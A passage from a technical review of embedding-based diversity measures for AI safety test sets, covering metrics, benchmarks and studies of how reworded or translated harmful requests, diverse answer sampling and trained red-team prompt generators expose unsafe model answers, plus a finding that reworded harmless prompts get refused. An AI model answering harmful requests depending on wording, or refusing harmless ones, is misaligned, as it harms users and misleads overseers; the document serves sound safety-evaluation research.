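with 0 ln 0 counted as 0. The result is 1 if all the texts are identical and N if they are all mutually unrelated. Dataset A has two eigenvalues of 0.5, which gives a score of 2. Dataset B has one eigenvalue of 0.604 and 99 of 0.004, which gives about 12.

Graph Entropy measures how evenly distances are distributed. For each item, the analyst divides its distance to every other item by the total of those distances, then computes the entropy of the resulting shares:

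fᵢⱼ = d(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σₖ d(xᵢ, xₖ)

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ

In dataset A, each prompt is at distance 1 from 50 others and distance 0 from the rest, so its entropy is ln 50. In dataset B, each prompt is equally far from all 99 others, so its entropy is ln 99. Summed over 100 prompts, the entropy is 391 for dataset A and 460 for dataset B.

| Measure | A: two prompts, 50 copies each | B: 100 distinct prompts |
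|---|---|---|
| Remote-clique | 0.50 | 0.396 |
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.40 |
| MST dispersion (sum) | 1 | 39.6 |
| Vendi Score | 2 | 12.1 |
| Graph Entropy | 391 | 460 |

All four alternatives rank B above A. B's Vendi Score of 12 depends on the encoder as well as the prompts, so it should not be read as the number of kinds of prompt in B. The score is computed from raw cosines, which are affected by the encoder's baseline for unrelated texts. If 100 unrelated texts all had pairwise cosines equal to that baseline, their Vendi Score would be about 96 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (baseline 0.04) and about 8 with bge-base-en (baseline 0.67).

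Graph Entropy has the opposite problem because it measures how even the distances are, but not how large. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so 100 prompts with pairwise cosines of 0.99 also score 460, although they could be slight rewordings of one request. When distances do not vary much, each item's entropy is roughly ln(N − 1) − (σ/μ)²/2, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its distances. Ignoring scale helps when an encoder shrinks all distances by a similar factor, but it is a serious weakness when the prompts really are nearly the same.

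Real text behaves similarly. To test the emb-diversity software, Su and colleagues took 1,000 lines of news and replaced some with lines from other sources, keeping the total at 1,000 and every line between 201 and 300 characters.

| Sources | Mean distance | Vendi Score | Graph Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.812 | 90.1 | 6,898.4 |
| News, scientific abstracts | 0.917 | 137.6 | 6,897.5 |
| News, abstracts, GitHub | 0.941 | 178.8 | 6,900.9 |
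| News, abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 0.952 | 202.7 | 6,902.2 |

Adding the abstracts raises the mean distance by 0.105, while adding the fourth source raises it by only 0.011. The Vendi Score's growth slows less, with gains of 47.5 and 23.9 for the same two steps. Graph Entropy barely changes, and it falls slightly when the second source is added, probably because a mixture of two sources has short distances within each source and longer ones between them. The maximum Graph Entropy for 1,000 items is 1,000 × ln 999, or 6,906.8, so all four sets are within about 0.1% of it. The order in which Su and colleagues added the sources also affects these results, since each new source was more varied internally than the previous one.

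### Variety, balance and disparity

Measures of diversity disagree partly because the word "diversity" covers several properties. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, separated three of them in 2007. Variety is the number of categories in a collection. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over the categories. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other.

Suppose a safety dataset has 1,000 prompts in five categories. If 960 of them are about picking locks, the dataset has poor balance. If each category has 200 prompts but all five are ways of entering a building, balance is perfect but disparity is low. Replacing four of the categories with fraud, bioweapons, self-harm and malware would raise disparity without changing variety or balance. When a paper reports only one diversity score, readers have to guess which of these properties it reflects.

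When a dataset has reliable harm labels, its variety and balance can be measured without embeddings. Zhu and colleagues' VLSafetyBencher pipeline computes the entropy of the harm categories as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of items in each category. Five equal categories give an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, while one category with 96% of the items and four with 1% each give 0.22. Taking the exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of categories, which is 5 in the first case and about 1.25 in the second. Embeddings become useful for measuring variation within a category, or when there are no labels.

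### Testing 21 measures

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* includes a benchmark, EmbDivBench, that tests 21 measures on each of the three properties. For each property, Su and colleagues built sequences of five 10,000-item datasets in which that property increases while the other two properties stay fixed. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order.

| Property | What changes | What stays fixed |
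|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | Even spread, 10 broader groups |
| Balance | From half of all items in one category to an even spread | 50 categories, 10 broader groups |
| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups | 50 categories, even spread |

The simulated tier uses clusters of random points in 384 dimensions, so it has no text or encoder to add errors. The text tier uses Wikipedia sentences embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with topics as the categories and broader subject areas as the groups. Su and colleagues normally took at most five sentences from each article to keep any one article from dominating a topic. They repeated every sequence with five random seeds.

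Each measure's score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the datasets in the correct order and −1 if it reverses that order. With five datasets, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct order lowers the score to 0.9.

On simulated data, six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score and Graph Entropy, had average correlations of at least 0.9 on all three properties, with little variation between seeds. On text, no measure did. Graph Entropy had the highest correlation averaged over the three properties, at 0.88, equivalent to slightly more than one neighbouring swap per sequence. Cluster inertia, which adds up squared distances from items to the centres of their clusters, reached 0.85, Chamfer distance 0.82 and the Vendi Score 0.77. The correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half its value on simulated data.

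Su and colleagues looked for a measure that isolated one property, with a correlation of at least 0.9 with that property and no more than 0.2, in either direction, with the other two. They found none in either tier. A rise in any of these scores therefore isn't enough to tell whether a dataset gained categories, became more even or spread over more distant subjects.

Disparity was the hardest property to measure. The log-determinant, which measures the volume the embeddings span, ordered the simulated disparity sequences perfectly, but its correlation on text was only 0.24. The correlations on text were higher for Graph Entropy (0.80) and MST dispersion (0.68).

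That lead depended on the encoder. Su and colleagues re-embedded the same sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Graph Entropy's disparity correlation fell to 0.50 with Qwen3, and its average over the three encoders was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for MST dispersion. The results for mean pairwise distance also varied by encoder. It ordered the variety and balance sequences poorly with MiniLM and fairly well with Qwen3, while with E5 it did well on balance but poorly on variety. As one would hope, none of the measures tracked differences in topic when the encoder was trained to capture style.

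Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They recommend Chamfer distance or MST dispersion for measuring variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and MST dispersion for disparity. If no single property matters most, they suggest Graph Entropy as the first choice and the Vendi Score as the second.

The benchmark and the algebra both provide strong evidence against mean pairwise distance, but the evidence for Graph Entropy as a general score is weaker. Graph Entropy cannot detect a change that only moves all the items closer together, and none of the benchmark's sequences tests this. In the comparison of human and language-model essays with a style encoder, the human essays were on average almost four times as far apart and had a Vendi Score of 3.3 against 1.57, but their Graph Entropy was less than 1% higher.

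The text tier also provides limited evidence about safety prompts. It contains single sentences from English Wikipedia, with no jailbreaks, long prompts or model answers. When one of the researchers checked 750 sentences, 17.9% did not fit their assigned topic. Wikipedia's subject areas are also an imperfect guide to disparity, since "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" fall under different ones. The benchmark checks only the order of datasets, so it does not show how large a difference in score must be to matter.

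### Axioms for a diversity measure

Another way to judge measures is to state what any reasonable one should do and look for violations. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three axioms for datasets of a fixed size:

- *Monotonicity*: if some distances increase and none decrease, the score must increase.
- *Uniqueness*: replacing a copy of an existing item with an item that is not a copy must increase the score.
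- *Continuity*: tiny changes in the distances must not make the score jump.

They found that no existing measure they examined satisfied all three.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chamfer distance | No | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Largest pairwise distance | No | No | Yes |

They did not examine MST dispersion or Graph Entropy, but both violate monotonicity. MST dispersion does not change when a distance outside the tree increases, and Graph Entropy does not change when all distances increase by the same percentage.

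The Vendi Score's failure is less obvious. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example, moving one of three points away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of their points are more than 90 degrees apart, which might seem unusual for text, but the problem can also arise when no cosine is negative. Suppose two unrelated prompts, with a cosine of 0, each have a cosine of 0.6 with a third. The Vendi Score of the three prompts is 2.26. If the first two become more alike, with a cosine of 0.2, the score rises to 2.31. It rises because the third prompt was almost a combination of the other two, and it now has more content that they don't account for.

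A small example also illustrates uniqueness. One dataset contains three mutually unrelated prompts and a copy of one of them. A second dataset replaces the copy with a new prompt that has a cosine similarity of 0.58 to each of the three.

| Measure | With the copy | With the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-clique | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| MST dispersion | 2.00 | 1.27 |
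| Vendi Score | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Graph Entropy | 3.58 | 4.20 |

Most people would call the second set more diverse, since it has four different prompts instead of three. Only Graph Entropy increases, which shows that MST dispersion doesn't always satisfy uniqueness, though it doesn't prove that Graph Entropy always does.

Still, uniqueness is not always desirable. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that a measure with both uniqueness and continuity must give the same score regardless of which items have the extra copies. A set with 99 copies of one prompt and one of another would have to score the same as a set with 50 copies of each. That makes sense if diversity means coverage, because both sets contain the same two prompts, but it is wrong if diversity includes balance. The Vendi Score, which violates uniqueness, gives the even set a score of 2 and the uneven one about 1.06.

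In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose axioms that treat copies differently. They require that merging a dataset with an identical one leave the score unchanged, and their measure, DCScore, satisfies this. They also want the score to equal the number of samples when all of them are distinct, but DCScore only approaches that number, and only at a suitable setting. With cosine similarity and the setting used in EmbDivBench, 100 unrelated prompts would have a DCScore of about 2.7.

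In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) require that adding one exact copy of an item leave the diversity score unchanged. The basic form of PLDiv meets this requirement because it is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths in the minimum spanning tree, and a copy adds only a link of length 0. But adding a copy of one prompt to a set of two unrelated prompts lowers the Vendi Score from 2 to 1.89, because the set is no longer balanced.

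An earlier version of the PLDiv work, *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective* (Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), compared diversity measures on eight pairs of simulated point clouds. PLDiv's developers decided which cloud in each pair should count as more diverse, based on the geometric structure that PLDiv is meant to detect, so the comparison favors PLDiv. PLDiv scored the intended cloud as more diverse in all eight pairs, the Vendi Score in seven and DCScore in three.

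Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three of their axioms. Computing either is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large datasets, though they suggest that about 100 items might be manageable. For most safety datasets, a researcher therefore has to decide which violations of the axioms matter.

### Dataset size

Many diversity scores change with the number of items, even if the new items come from the same source. MST dispersion, when computed as a sum, usually grows because the tree has more links. Graph Entropy grows because it sums over more items. Dividing by N does not fully correct this, because the maximum per item, ln(N − 1), also grows with N. Chamfer distance tends to fall, because adding items can bring an existing item's nearest neighbour closer but can't push it further away.

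The Vendi Score usually increases with dataset size. If dataset B had 1,000 prompts instead of 100, still with pairwise cosines of 0.6, its Vendi Score would be about 31 instead of 12. Its remote-clique would hardly change, going from 0.396 to 0.400. A Vendi Score computed from cosines also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so a 384-dimensional encoder can never give a score above 384, however many prompts the dataset has.

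The number of samples needed to estimate a source's diversity depends partly on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the entropy behind the Vendi Score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so quadrupling the sample roughly halves the error. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that estimating diversity from a finite sample works in practice when the similarity function uses a limited number of dimensions, as cosine similarity does. With a Gaussian similarity function, which has no such limit, the scores had not settled at the sample sizes tested.

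The simplest way to compare the diversity of two datasets is to draw random subsets of equal size from both, score them and repeat. If one dataset has 800 prompts and the other 20,000, a researcher might draw 500 from each, 100 times, and report the range of scores. Removing exact copies first is reasonable when measuring coverage, but when measuring balance it would hide any imbalance the copies create.

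Computing time can also affect the choice. In EmbDivBench, for 10,000 items in 384 dimensions, the Vendi Score took about 0.3 seconds, mean pairwise distance 9.6 seconds, Graph Entropy 11 seconds, and MST dispersion 34 seconds. At 100,000 items, the emb-diversity software ran out of memory when computing MST dispersion on a machine with 200 gigabytes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan reduce the computation by building the tree from each item's nearest neighbours instead of from all pairs.

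### Outliers and gibberish

A diversity score cannot distinguish an original prompt from a broken one. Suppose five of the 100 prompts in dataset B become gibberish, and the encoder gives each of them a cosine similarity of 0 with every other prompt.

| Measure | Dataset B | With five gibberish prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-clique | 0.396 | 0.454 | +15% |
| Chamfer distance | 0.400 | 0.430 | +8% |
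| MST dispersion | 39.6 | 42.6 | +8% |
| PLDiv, using cosine distance | 3.96 | 5.01 | +27% |
| Vendi Score | 12.1 | 13.8 | +14% |
| Graph Entropy | 459.5 | 456.2 | −0.7% |

PLDiv changes most because it squares the link lengths. Graph Entropy falls because the distances become less even. Dataset B started with perfectly even distances, so any outlier would have lowered its Graph Entropy, and the drop doesn't show that the metric can detect nonsense. Where encoders actually place gibberish also has to be tested. If they put all of it in one small region of the space, Chamfer distance would change less.

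The risk is greater when a pipeline selects prompts to maximize a diversity score. Cevallos and colleagues prove that any best selection under remote-clique has a central item such that every item sufficiently far from it must also be in the selection. For cosine distance, the threshold is four times the average distance within the selection. If that average is 0.10, the selection must include every item in the pool more than 0.40 from the central item. In a tightly clustered pool of prompts, those items could be rare and valuable attacks, or text in the wrong language, encoding errors and fragments of web pages.

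*Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) argues that a good measure should not be highly sensitive to noise, but should count varied outputs as diverse even if they are unrealistic, which makes quality a separate question. Friedman and Dieng likewise say that researchers should use the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. VLSafetyBencher has some protection against rewarding nonsense, because it also considers how often an item draws harmful responses, and nonsense seldom would.

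A researcher scoring a finished dataset can remove invalid prompts, compute the score, and then recompute it without the 5% of prompts furthest from their nearest neighbours. If the second score changes the conclusion, the claim of diversity depends on those prompts, and the researcher should read them.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The table applies when the datasets being compared are the same size, are embedded with the same encoder and contain only valid prompts. A paper can still report mean pairwise distance alongside any embedding measure the table lists, to allow comparison with older papers. The table omits entropy computed on a grid over a UMAP projection because that score also depends on how the projection distorts distances.

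| Claim about the dataset | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It contains few near-copies | Chamfer distance, with a count of pairs above a tested similarity threshold | An average can hide a small group of copies |
| It covers many kinds of prompt | Number of labeled categories, or Chamfer distance and MST dispersion | Remove exact copies first |
| No kind of prompt dominates | Entropy of category labels, or Graph Entropy without labels | Keep the copies, and check that distances are not all small |
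| Its subjects are far apart | MST dispersion | Repeat with a second encoder, since evidence for this use is weakest |
| It is more diverse overall than another dataset | Vendi Score and Graph Entropy together | If they disagree, find out which property differs |
| Its embeddings are widely spread around their mean | Remote-clique | It does not detect clusters or copies |
| It will expose more failures in a model | None of these measures alone | Test the prompts on models and count distinct failures |

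## Testing whether embedding diversity means safety coverage

A dataset's safety coverage is the set of model failures that its prompts expose. Evidence is mixed on whether diversity scores track this coverage. Rewording a prompt adds little to a diversity score but can expose a failure that the original misses. However, when a model answers the same prompt many times, picking the most spread-out answers finds far more unsafe ones than picking at random.

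### Failures that only a rewording exposes

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put each of 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks into five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered all 1,850 prompts, and a sixth, Claude, judged whether each answer gave usable harmful help. On a sample of 185 answers, Claude agreed closely with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86).

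No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original, only six showed a significant difference, and in most of those six the reworded form drew fewer unsafe answers. But models answered different requests unsafely in different forms, so the share of requests answered unsafely in at least one form was well above the share answered unsafely in the original.

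| Model | Original form | Worst single form | Any of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues then calculated how many of these failing requests a tester would find with fewer forms. The average over the models and every possible choice of forms is 53% with one form, 73% with two, 85% with three and 93% with four. The one-form average ranges from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester using only the original English wording would find about 58%, based on the figures in the table, which is slightly more than with a typical form.

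Random variation between answers does not seem to explain the result, since repeating the original prompts five times on two of the models exposed no new failures. Changes in meaning don't explain it either. Counting only the rewordings that Claude judged faithful to the original intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only slightly, from 27.8% to 25.9%.

The percentages describe only these five forms, not coverage in general. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the forms are not a sample from any defined population of wordings. Three of the four rewordings also came from the same machine-translation tools. A sixth form might expose more failures, and each of the present five would then account for a smaller share of the total. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so failure rates may differ for current ones.

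### What near-duplicate removal can delete

Zhou and colleagues did not embed their prompts, so applying their results to embedding metrics requires inference. Suppose a near-duplicate filter treated all five forms of a request as copies and kept one at random. On average, testing only the remaining prompts would miss 47% of the failing requests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would find about 38 failing requests instead of 103.

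The number of forms a real filter would remove depends on its encoder and threshold. The English paraphrases are probably at high risk of removal. A Chinese translation is more likely to be kept if the encoder aligns languages poorly, so better multilingual alignment could make the loss worse.

Diversity scores have the same problem. Suppose each original request is 0.40 from its nearest neighbour and each wording is 0.10 from the closest other wording of the same request (both distances are invented). The Chamfer distance, which is the mean distance to the nearest neighbour, is then 0.40 for the 370 originals and 0.10 for all 1,850 prompts. The larger set scores only a quarter as high on diversity, although on average it exposes about two-thirds more failing requests.

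Still, rewording may not be the best use of a limited number of test prompts. Across the five models, the original requests failed 12.4% of the time on average. At that rate, 1,850 distinct requests would expose about 229 failing requests, compared with about 76 for 370 requests in five forms each. This supports the usual preference for variety when the aim is to find as many failing requests as possible. Rewordings are more useful for checking whether a request that looks safe in one form is also safe in others. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in their original form but unsafe in another.

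A researcher can get both benefits by grouping near-duplicates instead of deleting them. Each group counts as one request, so a request with many copies cannot dominate the average. A group fails if any of its members fails. The groups should be similar in size, because a request with ten wordings has more chances to fail than a request with two.

The same precaution applies to tests of excessive refusal. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and found that 6% to 18% were answered normally in their original wording but refused in at least one rewording.

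### Where spreading out finds more failures

The main evidence in favour of diversity comes from sampling answers. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) kept each harmful prompt fixed and looked for rare unsafe answers to it. Their method starts 1,024 answers, pauses after a few dozen words and continues only a subset. It repeats this until 16 or 64 complete answers remain.

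At each pause, the method looks for the subset of partial answers with the best weighted sum of two quantities. The first is the text's probability under the tested model, which helps to keep out nonsense. The second is the mean pairwise distance between the partial answers (remote-clique without the self-pairs). Each embedding is an average of the tested model's last-layer activations, and the distance is the angle between embeddings.

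Hajra and colleagues tested four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. They counted a prompt as exposing a failure if at least one answer was unsafe. Their comparison included diverse beam search, an older method that encourages answers to use different words.

| Method | Prompts exposing a failure, 16 answers | Prompts exposing a failure, 64 answers |
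|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |
| Selection for spread-out answers | 83% | 96% |

Completing all 1,024 answers also exposed failures on about 96% of prompts, so 64 selected answers did about as well as the full set.

The gain must come from the selection rule, not from the larger starting pool alone, because picking 16 of the 1,024 openings at random and completing them would be equivalent to ordinary random sampling. In a check on one model and benchmark, success also rose with the weight given to diversity, then levelled off.

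The pool requires more computation, though. With answers of up to 512 tokens, selecting 16 takes about 94,000 generated tokens, enough for 184 complete random answers. Comparing 16 selected answers with 16 random ones is fair if people have to read every answer. But if computation is the main constraint, the comparison should include more random answers, which would narrow the gap.

Mean pairwise distance works well here, despite its flaws as a general measure, because refusals tend to resemble each other and unsafe answers tend to lie elsewhere. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe. A random sample of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing one. If the refusals form one tight cluster and the unsafe answers another, the set of 16 with the highest mean distance contains eight from each. Mean distance ignores variety within the clusters, but that doesn't matter when the goal is to find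 at least one unsafe answer.

Prompts need not be arranged this way, since Zhou and colleagues' results show that a prompt a model handles safely can be a rewording of one it doesn't. The sampling result is therefore good evidence for spreading out answers but only weak evidence for spreading out prompts. Even for answers, the result depends on unsafe answers being far enough from refusals. Hajra and colleagues observed this but say it may not hold for every model or prompt.

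Hajra and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to prefer refusals over the unsafe answers that each method had found, then sampled 64 random answers per prompt. The share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer fell from 75% to 36% after training on examples from random sampling, and to 24% after training on examples from diverse sampling. This result is more convincing than a rise in measured diversity because it does not depend on an embedding score. However, diverse sampling usually also found more unsafe answers per prompt, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

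### Coverage in the tested model's own features

A general-purpose encoder may respond to many differences that have nothing to do with safety. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures coverage with features from the model under test. It borrows the idea of coverage from software testing, where the term means the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs.

Their procedure starts with 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set. For each one, they record the activations in the model's middle layers, then find the 64 perpendicular directions along which these activations vary most. The score of a test prompt x on direction j is

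fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's activation vector, μ is the mean for the calibration set and vⱼ is the direction. RACC turns these scores into six measures of coverage. The simplest is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt exceeds a threshold, so reaching 34 of the 64 gives 0.53. Another divides the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and counts how many clusters the test prompts reach. The other four count which directions dominate a prompt, how many levels of intensity the prompts cover, which pairs of directions occur together, and which clusters have a test prompt far from their centre.

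Unlike Chamfer distance and remote-clique, these measures can never fall when a prompt is added. To test whether they rise for the right reasons, Wei and colleagues added four kinds of prompt to sets from SorryBench and ORBench-Toxic, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives the average change across three models for the six RACC measures and five older measures based on individual neurons.

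| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More from the same benchmark | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

Harmless prompts raised RACC only slightly, but they raised the neuron measures more than any other kind of prompt did. Increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten, with the number of prompts fixed at 100, raised RACC by 52% on average, compared with 1% for the neuron measures. In another test, Wei and colleagues ranked batches of attack prompts, 70% of which had failed, by how much coverage each batch added. The first half of the ranking contained about 110 successful attacks with RACC and 89 with the neuron measures.

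These results show that RACC is better than the neuron measures, which are weak baselines. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with Chamfer distance, the Vendi Score or any other measure computed from a sentence encoder, so it is unclear whether using the model's internals has any advantage over those measures.

RACC may also measure topic more than danger. Its directions are those along which harmful prompts differ from each other, and the paper's examples correspond to subjects such as harassment, weapons and self-harm. The prompt that most increased the measure of paired directions was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers.

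Its sensitivity to successful attacks is less consistent than the averages suggest. Wei and colleagues tested the Vicuna model on SorryBench at several settings, and at every one, adding ordinary harmful prompts raised the three measures of individual directions at least as much as adding successful jailbreaks did. With another model, Qwen, two of the six measures were at or near their maximum before the researchers added any prompts, so they could hardly rise.

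RACC and the rewording study also lead to different conclusions about what a test set should contain. Wei and colleagues regard rewordings as redundant, so they require that adding them not increase coverage. This works for measuring the range of harms, but a tester who pruned a dataset this way could delete the wordings that make a model fail. RACC also requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models, and the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters.

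### Coverage of an explicit taxonomy

Outside testers can measure coverage against a written list of what a dataset should contain. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues favour this approach in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) because they consider cosine distance scores "coarse metrics that do not provide actionable insights". A researcher can learn from a low score that something is missing, but not what to add.

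In their procedure, a language model proposes the main factors along which the data should vary, then expands each factor into a tree of increasingly specific categories. It generates each set of subcategories several times, then critiques and revises the results in a separate step. To score a dataset, the model assigns every item to the most relevant category in each tree. Coverage at a given level is the share of its categories that contain at least one item.

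For a dataset on break-ins, one tree might divide targets into 4 types of building and 20 subtypes. If the prompts reach all 4 types but only 9 subtypes, coverage is 100% at the first level and 45% at the second. The researcher can then write prompts for the 11 empty subtypes.

Davidson and colleagues compared real and synthetic datasets in cybersecurity, law, mathematics and other academic subjects. The real data was sometimes more diverse and sometimes less diverse by mean cosine distance, but it almost always covered less of the taxonomy. The two measures can clearly disagree, but it is harder to conclude that the taxonomy was right, because the researchers generated the synthetic data by sampling from taxonomies, apparently the same ones they used for scoring.

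The taxonomy can also be incomplete. When Davidson and colleagues compared generated taxonomies with six made by experts, the generated ones contained 74% of the experts' concepts in fields with an established classification, such as animal classes, and 78% in more open-ended fields. Asking the model for a taxonomy without the repeated attempts and criticism gave only 52% and 50%. A dataset could therefore cover every category in its taxonomy and still miss a whole type of harm. Embeddings can help find these gaps, because prompts that lie far from all the others may belong to a category that nobody listed.

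None of these experiments measured safety failures. The closest evidence comes from training a small model on the synthetic data. Training worked best when the data covered the taxonomy broadly and included several versions of each combination of categories, which suggests that variants within a category are not always redundant.

A safety taxonomy can include wording as a factor, so that rewordings count toward coverage. The researcher then needs to count combinations of harm and wording as well as the categories of each. With five harms and five forms of wording, five prompts could include every harm and every form but cover only 5 of the 25 combinations. Zhou and colleagues found that failures depend on how a request and a form combine, so testing the other 20 combinations could reveal failures that the five prompts miss.

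### Diversity as a training reward

Some researchers train one model to write prompts that test another, using a diversity score as a reward. Any flaw in the score can then shape the prompts. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined a reward from an earlier method, curiosity-driven red teaming. This reward is higher when a new prompt has a lower average cosine similarity to all previous prompts.

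The reward stagnates as the history grows. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of s to the t prompts before it. If the model writes the same prompt again, the average similarity becomes (ts + 1)/(t + 1), so the repetition lowers the reward by

(1 − s)/(t + 1)

With s = 0.1, this penalty is 0.09 after 9 prompts but only 0.00009 after 9,999, so the model can find one unusual prompt and repeat it with almost no penalty. For embeddings of length 1, a prompt's average similarity to the history equals its dot product with the history's mean vector. Once the history is long, each new prompt barely changes that vector, so the reward keeps pushing prompts away from the same direction.

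Zhao and colleagues instead use the average similarity to the 16 nearest previous prompts. After 16 exact repetitions, all 16 neighbours are copies and the average similarity is 1, the worst possible value. Under the old reward, 16 repetitions after 10,000 prompts would raise an average of 0.100 to only about 0.101. DiveR-CT also stops rewarding further increases in harmfulness once the answers' average reaches a set threshold, which leaves the model freer to increase variety.

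Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the neighbours by training three versions of DiveR-CT that differed only in which previous prompts the reward used. All three had a success rate of 68% or 69%. Higher values mean more diversity in every column, and the Vendi Scores are rescaled.

| Previous prompts used in the reward | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score, embeddings | Vendi Score, word sequences | Dissimilarity in word sequences |
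|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.896 | 0.792 |
| 16 nearest | 0.391 | 0.123 | 0.964 | 0.834 |
| Nearest one | 0.388 | 0.113 | 0.899 | 0.837 |

Using all previous prompts gave the highest mean pairwise distance, the measure closest to that reward, but lower scores than the 16-neighbour version on the other three measures. This would be expected if training had exploited a weakness in the score. However, the differences in the embedding measures are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

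A method can also appear more diverse simply because it succeeds less often, so Zhao and colleagues compared methods at similar success rates. As they lowered the threshold for harmfulness, DiveR-CT's success rate fell from 87% to 49%, and its mean pairwise distance rose from 0.378 to 0.402. DiveR-CT and the earlier method also use a classifier to discourage gibberish, which a novelty reward might otherwise encourage.

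The embedding results are limited as evidence of coverage because the same encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, supplied both the reward and the final scores. Higher scores could partly reflect training to optimize that encoder's distances. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence by pairing the generated prompts with refusals and fine-tuning the target, a small model based on GPT-2, on those pairs. Models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted attacks from three separate benchmarks better than models trained on prompts from the earlier methods.

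A researcher who trains on a diversity score should hold out at least one other measure for evaluation. Scoring the prompts with a second encoder would help show whether the gains are specific to the encoder used in training. Counting distinct failures on a model not used in training would test more directly whether the prompts cover more of what can go wrong.

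## Scoring similarity and convergence among model outputs

Researchers use average cosine similarity to compare several answers from one model, answers from different models, and answers produced at different times. A high or rising average means something different in each case. Such an average can also come from a shared prompt or a stock refusal, even when the answers don't agree in substance.

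### One model, several models, and successive turns

Suppose a model answers one prompt n times, and its answers have the embeddings x₁ to xₙ. The average over all pairs measures how much the model repeats itself:

within-model similarity = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), over all pairs with i < j

If another model answers the same prompt k times, with embeddings y₁ to yₖ, each pair contains one answer from each model:

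between-model similarity = 1/(nk) Σ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ), over all i and j

Averaging similarity over within-model and between-model pairs together can hide whether models give the same mix of answers or each repeats a different one. Suppose two models choose between two unrelated ideas whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0. If each model uses each idea half the time, average similarity is about 0.5 both within and between models. If one model always uses one idea and the other model always uses the other, similarity is 1 within models and 0 between them. With many answers, the pooled average is about 0.5 in both cases.

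Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics and collected 50 answers per model on each topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.805 within models, and their pooled figures imply about 0.65 between models. On average, answers from the same model were therefore more similar than answers from different models.

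For a conversation, researchers can compare each turn with the next. If a model's answers in T turns have the embeddings x₁ to x_T, then

successive-turn similarity = 1/(T − 1) Σ cos(xₜ, xₜ₊₁), over t = 1 to T − 1

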